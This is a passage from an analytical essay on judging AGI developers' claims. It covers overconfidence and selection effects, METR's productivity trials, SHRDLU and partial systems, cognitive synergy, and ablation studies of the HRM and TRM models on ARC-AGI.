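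The need for funding gives developers another reason to sound certain. A founder who tells investors that the architecture may lack two or three unknown ideas is competing with one who says that only engineering remains. The cautious founder may get less money, so after a few rounds a disproportionate share of the surviving projects will have leaders who sounded sure. Some of those leaders will be exaggerating and others will be sincere. This argument rests only on incentives, and the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

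### Optimists go into the field

People also choose which field to work in. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* groups the AI forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala used according to who made them. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. These dates are only indirect evidence of confidence in particular ideas, but someone who thinks an approach is nearly complete will usually give an earlier date.

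Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, noted that about 85 per cent of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. She considered three explanations. AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own projects will take, a common error known as the planning fallacy. They might know something that has not yet reached other researchers. Or people who think AGI is close might be more likely to work on it. She found it hard to imagine that this last effect played no part, but she could not separate the three explanations because they would all produce similar data.

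The third explanation is a selection effect, which can occur even if no team is biased. Suppose the true quality of 100 teams' approaches follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures spread, and here it means that about two-thirds of the approaches score between -1 and 1. Each team estimates the quality of its own approach with some error. The errors follow the same distribution and are unrelated to quality, so teams are as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves.

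Each estimate is the team's true quality plus an error. The variances of quality and error (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the most confident team expects a quality of about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of a high estimate, and the team's true quality averages only about 1.8.

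The most confident team will still be better than the average team about 99 times in 100. But the best of the 100 approaches will have a quality of about 2.5 on average, so it will often belong to another team.

The most confident team overestimates its approach more when quality is harder to judge. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, that team expects a quality of about 5.6, but the true quality averages 1.1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the team expects 2.8 and the true quality averages 2.2. AGI is probably closer to the first case, because a team can work for years without a clear test of its main idea.

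Entry into the field has a similar effect. If errors again have a standard deviation of 1, and only teams with an estimate above 2 start a project, about 8 of the 100 will start one. They will expect an average quality of 2.6, while their true average is 1.3. Someone who surveyed those eight teams would find that all were optimistic and most had overrated themselves, although no team was biased before the selection.

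A team could correct for this if it knew how widely quality and errors varied. If both varied equally, it should halve its estimate, and even the most confident team would then be right on average. An outsider can make the same correction by adjusting the team's claim towards the record of comparable projects. The size of the adjustment depends on how well developers can judge such an approach from the inside, and nobody has measured this well for AGI.

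This example doesn't fully explain why people who start businesses are so optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' perceived chances for success*, surveyed 2,994 new business owners. 81 per cent put their chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33 per cent said 10 in 10. Only 39 per cent thought a business like theirs had a 7 in 10 chance or better if somebody else ran it. Poorly prepared owners were just as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

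Selection could account for much of the high average, because people who expected to fail would mostly not have started. But it can't justify the third of owners who treated success as certain. The result on preparation is a stronger reason to doubt that confidence is good evidence, since owners could have taken their preparation into account. However, they answered after they had committed themselves, which may have made them more confident than they were when they decided. An AGI founder who has hired staff and raised money is in much the same position.

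### Misjudging work they had just done

Attachment and funding can't be the whole explanation, because people also misjudge things they have little reason to promote. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

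The developers in the study forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. For a task that would take an hour without AI, these figures mean that they expected to need 46 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 48, and actually needed 71.

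The programmers had not invented the tools and had no obvious stake in them. They were judging their own work on software they knew well, yet they thought the tools saved them time when the tools actually slowed them down. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting a time saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent, so an outsider is not automatically a better judge.

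The trial was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers were unusually familiar with their projects, and fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. In a note on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) said that people's poor estimates of the speedup were a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

The organisation tried again in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the time by 18 per cent for the ten who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility of no change.

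METR considers even these estimates unreliable because of another selection effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made the problem worse. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, so programmers who say AI helps them may now be right, even if they overestimate how much.

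Those figures have become large. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but median increases of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the measure. The difference matters because AI may make it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

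METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively explains this by saying that they knew about the earlier trial and had adjusted their estimates. They may also have adjusted too far, or their work may have given AI less to do. If the first explanation is right, telling people about a bias can make them less prone to it. An AGI developer would then have a reason to keep a record of its past forecasts and look at it before making a new one.

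### What developers know

Developers are still worth listening to. They know which results were easy to get, which experiments failed and which parts of the system they don't understand, and outsiders often know none of this.

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) drew on such knowledge in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* by having authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, another leading machine-learning conference, rank their own papers by quality. In all, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. Over the next sixteen months, the papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had come first in at least one author's ranking.

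The authors' rankings also predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores. Among accepted papers, an author's first choice averaged 27.4 citations and the last choice 13.8. When Su and colleagues sorted each author's papers by final review score instead, the top paper averaged 25.6 and the bottom one 17.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The most-cited paper in the study, with 979 citations, had been ranked first by its authors, but the reviewers had scored it below the same authors' other submissions.

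Citations are an imperfect measure, since authors may put more effort into publicising the papers they like best. Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but they could hardly account for every talk and conversation. The result is still consistent with the overconfidence at NeurIPS, because an author can overrate all her papers and still know which is best. Asking her to rank them uses that knowledge, and she can't inflate them all at once in a ranking.

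An outsider could therefore ask an AGI team to rank its own components from most to least proven, or to say which of its planned abilities is most likely to fail. These questions should produce better information than asking whether the architecture is sound. The rankings won't be perfect, since NeurIPS co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed roughly a third of the time.

### Is everyone really above average?

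Some of the popular evidence for overconfidence is also weaker than it looks. Psychologists have repeatedly found that most people rate themselves as better than average. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) reviewed many studies and found the effect robust, though smaller for abilities than for personality traits. But people may not use "average" to mean the middle of the group.

Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median*, asked 288 American students to compare themselves with another student on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good. On fairly easy abilities, such as getting along with people, they rated themselves at 4.79 against an "average" student. They gave almost the same rating, 4.86, against a student who was better than only 40 per cent of the others. Against a student in the middle,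 they gave 4.31. They still overrated themselves, but much of the effect had come from the word "average". On artistic abilities, which people find harder, they did not rate themselves above average.

Most people can reasonably think that they are probably in the better half, according to an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, a research blog. Suppose 100 teams take an easy first test, and all 50 of the better teams pass, along with 30 of the worse ones. A team that knows only that it passed has a 50 in 80 chance, or 62.5 per cent, of being in the better half. The 80 teams that passed can each correctly say that they are probably better than the median. They go wrong only if they treat passing an easy test as strong evidence that they are better.

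These objections weaken the Swedish survey, which asked people to compare themselves with others in general. They don't affect the DNA study or the NeurIPS forecasts, because those compared what developers reported or expected with a definite outcome. AGI developers are also claiming to have the key ideas they need, which is a bolder claim than being above average. A team could be better than some of its rivals and still lack most of those ideas.

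### When the experts were too cautious

Developers can also be right while the rest of the field is too pessimistic. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Such a large change in one year suggests that AI had improved faster than many researchers expected.

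People with a good record of forecasting political events were surprised too. In 2022, a group of 33 such forecasters gave a median 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, some of the group's predictions about how much computing power developers would use to train AI have already proved wrong. Between 2022 and 2023, another group of forecasters, who had studied AI more closely, moved their dates for AGI much earlier.

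This pattern isn't universal. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted 32 milestones, and judged their predictions about right overall. The experts in METR's trial overestimated what AI could do for experienced programmers in early 2025. People can be too slow to see where the technology is going and still expect too much of the current version.

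If the field has underrated progress, then scaled-up neural networks, which produced most of that progress, deserve more credit than their critics gave them. A team with an unrelated architecture can't claim the same credit just because experts once doubted both approaches.

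## What does a working partial system prove?

Most complicated software does something useful long before anyone finishes it. A half-built web browser can show simple pages, and a half-built chess program can at least make legal moves. We would therefore expect a team with most of the architecture for general intelligence to have something impressive running. Other people can also try a partial system, meaning a working program that contains some of the planned architecture, which gives it an advantage over a developer's confidence.

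Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, relied on this expectation when they asked the US Defense Department's research agency to keep funding their laboratory at MIT. They thought an intelligence had many separate, interacting parts, and admitted that a reader might wonder whether tens, hundreds or millions of problems remained. They guessed that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and wrote that the topics their laboratory had already considered were "a significant fraction of what is necessary". To show that the number was manageable, they promised demonstrations that joined several parts. In one, a person would tell a computer in ordinary English that a circuit board probably had a faulty diode, and the computer would use a camera to find the diode and a mechanical hand to replace it. They said they would be surprised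 if any of their milestones took as much as three years.

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, was a breakthrough in language, but it became the standard example of an impressive partial system that did not lead to anything near general intelligence. Some AGI developers have since made the opposite complaint about judging a project by its partial systems. They say a sound project may have nothing impressive to show until it is almost complete.

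### SHRDLU and its blocks

Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes a system that answered questions, carried out commands and accepted new information in ordinary typed English. Its world was a picture on a screen, with a table, coloured blocks and pyramids, a box, and an arm that could move things. To pick up the big red block, the program first moved a green one off the top. A user could define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program would then build one. It could also explain why it had moved something, because it kept a record of its goals and subgoals. Each time the user asked "why" again, it gave the next goal up, until it reached the user's own request.

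The program's grammar and meaning parts worked together. Given the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar part first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single object. The meaning part searched the facts about the scene and found no such pyramid. The grammar part then parsed the command again, taking "the block in the box" as the destination. Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm*, wrote that few earlier AI programs could find any structure in a reasonably complex English sentence, while linguists' systems left out inference and knowledge of the world. He thought that combining the two, even in a very limited way, had produced considerable results.

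SHRDLU's definitions didn't cover the ways people use the same words outside the blocks world. Its definition of "pick up" was a procedure for grasping an object and raising the hand. Wilks pointed out that this doesn't help with a sentence about picking up one's bags and running for a train. Ambiguous words had been the key problem in machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s, but he found only one clearly ambiguous word in the program, "contain", which means one thing for a box and another for a stack. The blocks world was also closed, so conclusions followed with certainty, whereas someone who reads that soldiers fired at some women, and that several fell, works out who fell from a general expectation that has exceptions.

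About a year after publishing the system, Winograd stopped work on it and began another system based on different principles. He later said he had worked through the published dialogue line by line, and that a user who asked something else had only some chance of getting an answer.

### The first-step fallacy

The "first-step fallacy", named by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is the assumption that early success puts a project on the way to its goal. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, objects that calling something a first step already assumes a successful last one. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared early AI to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

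A monkey that climbs a tree to reach the moon does get a few metres closer. Height is a reasonable measure of its progress, but climbing trees can't take it all the way. Winograd's program SHRDLU had a similar problem. As he added words, the number of sentences it could handle would have gone up. But somebody had to write a procedure for each word, and the number would not have shown that this method worked only while words had a few fixed meanings.

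But pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a step leads nowhere. Dreyfus goes on to make the much stronger claim that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. He had overreached before. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robot arms have since played.

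One of Mitchell's examples also looks wrong in hindsight. She listed three systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was general, but GPT-3's successors are among the most general systems anyone has built. An observer in 2020 could have seen a relevant difference, since users could give GPT-3 tasks nobody had designed it for, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

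People usually learn only later which steps were on the right path. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if symbolic AI had succeeded, we would now call SHRDLU an early example of a machine with understanding. I think the post is right that the researchers' belief was not unreasonable at the time. Still, the 1973 proposal contained a warning sign. Other groups were already connecting SHRDLU to their own programs, but Minsky and Papert noted that none of these uses went beyond its original formal capacity.

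### "UNDERSTAND" or "G0034"

Drew McDermott, who had worked on language at the MIT laboratory, thought that researchers misled themselves partly by naming parts of their programs after mental faculties. In a passage from *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) that Mitchell reprints, he says that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the programmer should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs part of understanding.

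Some parts of SHRDLU do better on this test than others. One procedure checked whether anything rested on a block, moved it away, and repeated this until the top was clear. If Winograd had called it G0034, anyone who watched it run could soon have worked out a good name for it. SHRDLU also had a word for owning things, so a user could type that the blue pyramid was his, and the program would store this and use it to answer later questions. If that word had been G0034, people would have seen only a list of objects, marks beside some of them, and rules for adding more marks. Nothing in it concerned buying, lending or theft, so few people would have guessed that it stood for ownership.

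Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests. Researchers had named some well-known ones after reading comprehension and general language understanding, and when programs outscored people on them, the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Many of the tests contained statistical patterns that let a program find the right answers without having the skill. Language models have improved enormously since 2021, but a team can still name a test after the ability it hopes to show its system has.

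McDermott ridiculed another habit common among teams with partial systems. Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of McDermott's paper of the same title, describes a researcher who finds the faults in version I of a program and then acts as though he already had version II. A frank list of faults is useful to an outsider, but it isn't evidence that the team can fix them.

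### Ten components, of which six do almost nothing

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), who both worked on OpenCog, defend projects with weak partial systems. They begin with a disagreement about tests such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, answering questions about a story, or learning an unfamiliar video game. Some researchers think each of these tests captures the core of general intelligence, while others expect somebody to pass it with a specialised program. Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that this disagreement may not be due only to a failure to think of the right test.

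Its first premise is that general intelligence is "tricky", at least with limited computing power, meaning that small changes in how a system is built can greatly change what it does.

The second is cognitive synergy, which the post illustrates with ten components that help one another. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may do hardly anything.

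The post's third premise, "tricky cognitive synergy", is that for any task somebody can build a much simpler program that does better than the six components. A component that has to work with nine others needs to be more flexible than one built for a single job, so it may be more complicated and harder to build. Goertzel and Wigmore say this matched their experience with OpenCog.

If all this is true, specialised programs will beat an incomplete AGI on any test, and no such test can measure progress. They conclude that developers needn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results, and that a lack of them need not mean a project is on the wrong path. Two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use either. They admit that they have proved nothing and that nobody has a definite list of ten components, and say they would celebrate the discovery of a good measure. That last claim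 seems sincere, since Goertzel had suggested preschool-style tests for early systems three years earlier, in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008).

The premise about trickiness is plausible for hand-designed programs, where one wrong line can stop the whole program from working. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher who commented on the post, thought that it also applied inside each component. He pictured a mapping from designs to behaviour. If the mapping is smooth, a small change in design is enough to make a system slightly better, but otherwise the slightly better system may have a completely different design, and a team can adjust its program for years without reaching it. This also fits SHRDLU, which performed well although its design was very far from a general one. If Loosemore is right, a system's performance can make the remaining design work look either smaller or larger than it is.

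Cognitive synergy has to be very strong for the example to work. If ten components contributed separately, six would give 60 per cent of the full ability. If all the ability came from pairs working together, six components would give a third of it, because they contain 15 of the 45 possible pairs. If it all came from groups of five, eight components would give 22 per cent, seven 8 per cent, and six only 2 per cent. This last case roughly matches the example, so the hypothesis requires most of general intelligence to come from about five or more components acting together. That could be true, but SHRDLU got visible benefits from combining only three components.

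The comparison with the brain is also doubtful. One commenter, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, liked the hypothesis because planning draws on several mental processes, so damage in different places can impair it. But people who have trouble planning after a brain injury usually keep many other abilities. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an injured adult brain has already learned a great deal, while an unfinished program may have learned nothing.

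The claim that a simpler program will win at any given task looked more plausible in 2011 than it does now. A single language model can translate, summarise and answer questions about a story, often better than programs built for only one of those tasks. The claim also covers only one task at a time. On an AGI mailing list, Russell Wallace suggested a test made up of many tasks. In an exchange reprinted below Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Goertzel objected that the results would depend on how the tester weighted the tasks. He added in the comments that a "grab-bag" of specialised programs would win until an AGI was rather advanced.

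He did think that a wide range of unannounced tasks might work as a test, because nobody could prepare for them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily. This prediction is more useful than the original argument because it could turn out to be false.

Goertzel also conceded that developers can measure progress within their own approach if they trust its principles. So the argument applies only to tests that measure what a system achieves and ignore how it works inside. A team can still show by experiment that one of its components helps another, even if a specialised program outperforms both.

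### Evolution, language models and excuses

The most obvious objection to this argument is that a team with a hopeless architecture could also blame its lack of results on missing components. Others can test that explanation only if the team lists the components beforehand and says when the system should start to work. OpenCog's developers rebuilt the system before anyone could settle whether it had reached that point.

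Another difficulty is that natural selection could not have kept six costly, useless components for a million years until the other four appeared. Each stage on the way to the human brain had to be useful, or at least not too harmful, so at least one gradual route to general intelligence exists. Loosemore's own plan depended on this. He thought evolution had reached, by trial and error, a region of fairly smooth designs around the human brain, and that developers should therefore stay close to human psychology.

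Engineers don't have to follow that route, and another design might do nothing until it was nearly complete. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that the last stage of human evolution made an enormous difference. But a chimpanzee can find food, use simple tools and recognise its companions, and a machine that could do everything a chimpanzee can would be a very impressive partial system. Evolution therefore gives some support to a late jump in ability, but very little to a long period in which nothing works.

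Language models are a more recent example of gradual improvement, and people found uses for each generation before the next arrived. They show that at least one method can produce broad ability without a long wait for the last component. They don't refute cognitive synergy, because a small language model has the same design as a large one with fewer parameters, while an incomplete OpenCog is missing entire components.

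They also weaken the original reason for believing in tricky synergy, which was that it would explain why progress is so hard to measure. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) write for Google DeepMind that tools for evaluating general intelligence are still lacking. Developers already had many impressive systems by then, so the difficulty of measuring progress is not, by itself, much evidence that incomplete systems must be useless.

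### Watching a system learn

Loosemore suggested judging a system by how it came to have a skill. A claim that a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would interest him only if the same system had a history of learning skills up to and including that one. He admitted that this was a gut feeling he couldn't make much more rigorous.

Goertzel called the approach sensible but said developers could cheat. They could program the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually, as though it were growing up. They could even present this as a good model of child development.

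His reply is convincing when the team supplies the history itself, but much less so when outsiders choose the skill and watch the system learn it. If they build a new kitchen gadget and give it to the robot the same day, nobody can have programmed the finished skill, and the outsiders can count how many attempts the robot needs and how much help the team gives. Loosemore's proposal then becomes very similar to Goertzel's own test with unannounced tasks, except that the outsiders record the learning as well as the final score.

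### How much should a lack of results count?

Suppose Goertzel and Wigmore are largely right, and almost no project has impressive results to show. To illustrate with invented numbers, say a sound but unfinished project has a 0.90 probability of having none, and an unsound one has a 0.95 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, so a lack of results would lower the probability of a team's claim from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 48.6 per cent.

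The gap is much larger on the ordinary view. If 30 per cent of sound projects and 80 per cent of unsound ones have nothing to show at this stage, the likelihood ratio is 0.375, and a claim with a starting probability of 10 per cent falls to 4 per cent. People who disagree about synergy therefore disagree mostly about how many sound projects would have nothing to show at this stage.

Even if we accept 0.90 and 0.95, these figures only explain why the missing results barely count against the team's claim, and they don't support it. To raise the claim's probability from 10 to 80 per cent, the team needs other evidence that favours the claim by about 38 to 1, after allowing for the missing results. A theory that explains known facts might provide some of this evidence, as might experiments on individual components, but repeating that incomplete systems are bound to be weak provides none.

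The excuse should also weaken as the system grows. Once a team has built and connected all ten components, a sound project might have only a 0.20 probability of showing nothing. If the probability for an unsound project stays at 0.95, the ratio falls to 0.21, and a claim that started at 10 per cent drops to about 2.3 per cent. Developers who say they have nearly everything therefore can't rely on an argument meant for a team with six of the ten components.

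With the same invented figures, success is more informative than failure. If only 10 per cent of sound projects and 5 per cent of unsound ones have impressive results, seeing such results doubles the odds that a project is sound, raising a 10 per cent probability to about 18 per cent. This increase depends on the results being of a kind that sound projects are more likely to produce. SHRDLU produced impressive dialogue using a method that could never have worked outside the blocks world.

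### What makes a partial system informative

Breadth is a good sign if the developers didn't build it one task at a time. A program that does twenty jobs with twenty hand-written modules is an example of Goertzel's grab-bag. One commenter on his post remarked that such a program would still be very useful if it recognised the type of problem and passed it to the right module. But to judge whether the architecture is general, an outsider needs to know how much code, training and adjustment the team added for each job, because a general architecture should need much less for the twentieth job than for the first.

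Transfer means using what a system has learned on one task to do another. SHRDLU did this on a small scale when it used a one-sentence definition both to recognise steeples and to build them, although it could already process every word in the definition. A stronger test would compare a system that has learned other games with an untrained copy. If the copy needs 1,000 attempts to learn a new game and the experienced system needs only 100, the experienced system has carried over a great deal, whereas if both need 1,000, it has carried over nothing useful. A reduction in attempts is more impressive the less the new game has in common with the earlier ones.

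Adding resources can show whether a method extends to the abilities a system still lacks. SHRDLU would only have answered the same questions sooner on a faster computer. For a project that depends on synergy between components, the important resource is another component. If adding a seventh component improves none of the first six, the developers have a reason to doubt the synergy, even if they expected the whole system to be weak.

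All these results are harder to explain away if the developers predicted them. Minsky and Papert did part of this when they described the diode repair and gave a time limit for their milestones. The prediction has to be specific, and outsiders have to check that the team hasn't already achieved the result in private. Suppose that half of sound projects and 5 per cent of unsound ones would meet such a prediction, and that the developers' claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true. Success would be ten times as likely for a sound project as for an unsound one, so it would raise that chance to about 53 per cent. Failure would lower it to about 5.5 per cent, so developers who don't believe their own claim have a good reason to avoid making the prediction.

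## How can one tell whether the claimed idea caused the result?

A team can predict a result, achieve it in public and still be wrong about why it happened. The training method, data preparation or number of attempts allowed may have mattered more than the advertised idea. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a useful example because several independent groups analyzed its components within little more than a year of its release.

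*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) described the system, HRM. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore that says it is building AGI. HRM had only 27 million parameters, a tiny number for a language model, and they trained it on only about a thousand examples for each kind of puzzle. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each show two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They reported that HRM scored 40.3 per cent. OpenAI's language model o3-mini-high had scored 34.5 per cent.

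Wang and colleagues credited HRM's brain-inspired architecture. In a press release the following month, Sapient Intelligence (2025) quoted its founder, Guan Wang, as saying that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person". He also said the company believed the model would reach and then surpass human intelligence.

### Four ingredients

The claimed idea was a pair of modules that work at different speeds. The fast module updates its internal state (a large set of numbers) several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast one's result, and the fast one starts again from there. Wang and colleagues think of the slow module as planning and the fast one as filling in the details. Both are small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

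An outer loop surrounds these modules. After HRM produces an answer, it feeds its internal state back in and produces another, up to sixteen times. During training, it receives a correction after every pass and also learns a score for deciding when to stop.

HRM also depends on puzzle identifiers. For each ARC puzzle, it receives one grid and the puzzle's identifier, without the example pairs a person would see. It has to learn in training which rule goes with which identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier wasn't in its training data. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts 27.3 million parameters in HRM's network and 448.7 million in its table of identifiers, so the advertised size, which leaves out the table, is only about 6 per cent of the total.

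The last ingredient is data augmentation, in which the developers create up to a thousand variants of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours. HRM answers all the variants, a program reverses the changes in its answers, and the two most common answers become its two permitted attempts.

Wang and colleagues disclosed all this. They also compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored about 21 per cent. But HRM had both a different architecture and an added outer loop with a stopping rule, so the comparison could not show which change had nearly doubled the score.

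### The result was real

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that are not available online. HRM scored 32 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), which gives the earlier claim as 41 per cent on 400 public tasks.

The drop is not very worrying. ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and it would have expected a system fitted too closely to the public tasks to score perhaps 10 per cent or less. With only 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of 32 per cent is roughly 23 to 41. HRM scored only 2 per cent on the 120 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

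The ARC-AGI-1 run took about nine hours and cost $148.50, so a sceptic can check a result like this quite cheaply when developers release their code, as Wang and colleagues did.

### The explanation was mostly wrong

ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM.

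*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures from ARC Prize's analysis. The table below combines them with the transformer score from the original paper. That score came from a separate experiment, so the small difference in the middle column means little. ARC Prize found the two designs about equal when each made a single pass.

| Design | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
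| Ordinary transformer | about 21% | 35.7% |
| HRM's two modules | about 19% | 39.0% |

Wang and colleagues compared the top left of this table with the bottom right, a difference of 18 points. Adding the outer loop to an ordinary transformer, without any hierarchy, gains about 15 of those points. The two modules add about 3 points with the loop and nothing without it. Even those 3 points may come from extra computation rather than the hierarchy, since one pass through HRM amounts to running 24 layers, while the original paper's transformer of the same size had eight.

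Adding one refinement step raised HRM's score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. When ARC Prize trained a model with up to sixteen passes and tested it with only one, it still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Training HRM to refine its answers seems to have improved its first answer, which is a different effect from spending more computation on each puzzle during the test.

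The loop was not new either. ARC Prize compared it with the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also passes its state repeatedly through the same network and learns when to stop. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that HRM's developers had themselves placed their work in that tradition.

ARC Prize also trained HRM on only the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, and the score fell from 41 to 31 per cent. HRM therefore got most of its score by fitting the particular tasks in the test, and relatively little by learning from other puzzles. This wasn't cheating, because the answers to the test grids remained hidden. HRM also did almost as well with 300 variants as with the full thousand.

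The developers defended the identifiers to ARC Prize, saying that showing HRM the example pairs directly had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that the identifiers did much better with the small amount of data in ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison, and the comments it reports do not address the hierarchy. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described HRM as an architecture that its inventors believed could surpass transformers entirely, although HRM is itself a pair of transformers.

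### A smaller model does better

Jolicoeur-Martineau, at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, complained that the HRM paper had no table of ablations and relied too heavily on biology. The alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has a single two-layer network. It keeps two states, but the TRM paper describes them simply as the current answer and a scratchpad.

TRM, which has 7 million parameters not counting its table of codes, scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 for HRM. It solved 87.4 per cent of the very hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 55.0 for HRM. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its Sudoku score to 82.4. These results are stronger evidence against the original explanation than those of ARC Prize's transformer, which only came close to HRM.

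A similar difficulty soon arose for recursion, TRM's advertised idea. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, December 2025) examined a trained copy that ARC Prize had used for verification. The copy scored 38.25 per cent after its first recursion step and 40.5 after its last, so the later steps added only about 2 points. Voting over a thousand variants added 10.75 points. The paper limits these conclusions to that copy, and recursion could still have mattered during training, as the outer loop did in HRM.

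They also gave the model wrong or blank puzzle codes, and its score fell to zero. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the code is the only thing that identifies which rule TRM should apply. A person given the instructions for a different puzzle would also fail.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied how HRM solves Sudoku puzzles and concluded that it was guessing. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly with each pass, which looks like gradual reasoning. But on a single hard puzzle, the error usually stays level for many passes and then suddenly drops to zero, or never drops at all. HRM could fail even on a puzzle with one empty cell.

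They then added easier puzzles to the training data and gave the model more varied attempts, which raised its score from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent. Such a large improvement is some evidence for the explanation that led to it, although extra attempts would also help a system that reasons well but makes occasional mistakes.

### Where ablation misleads

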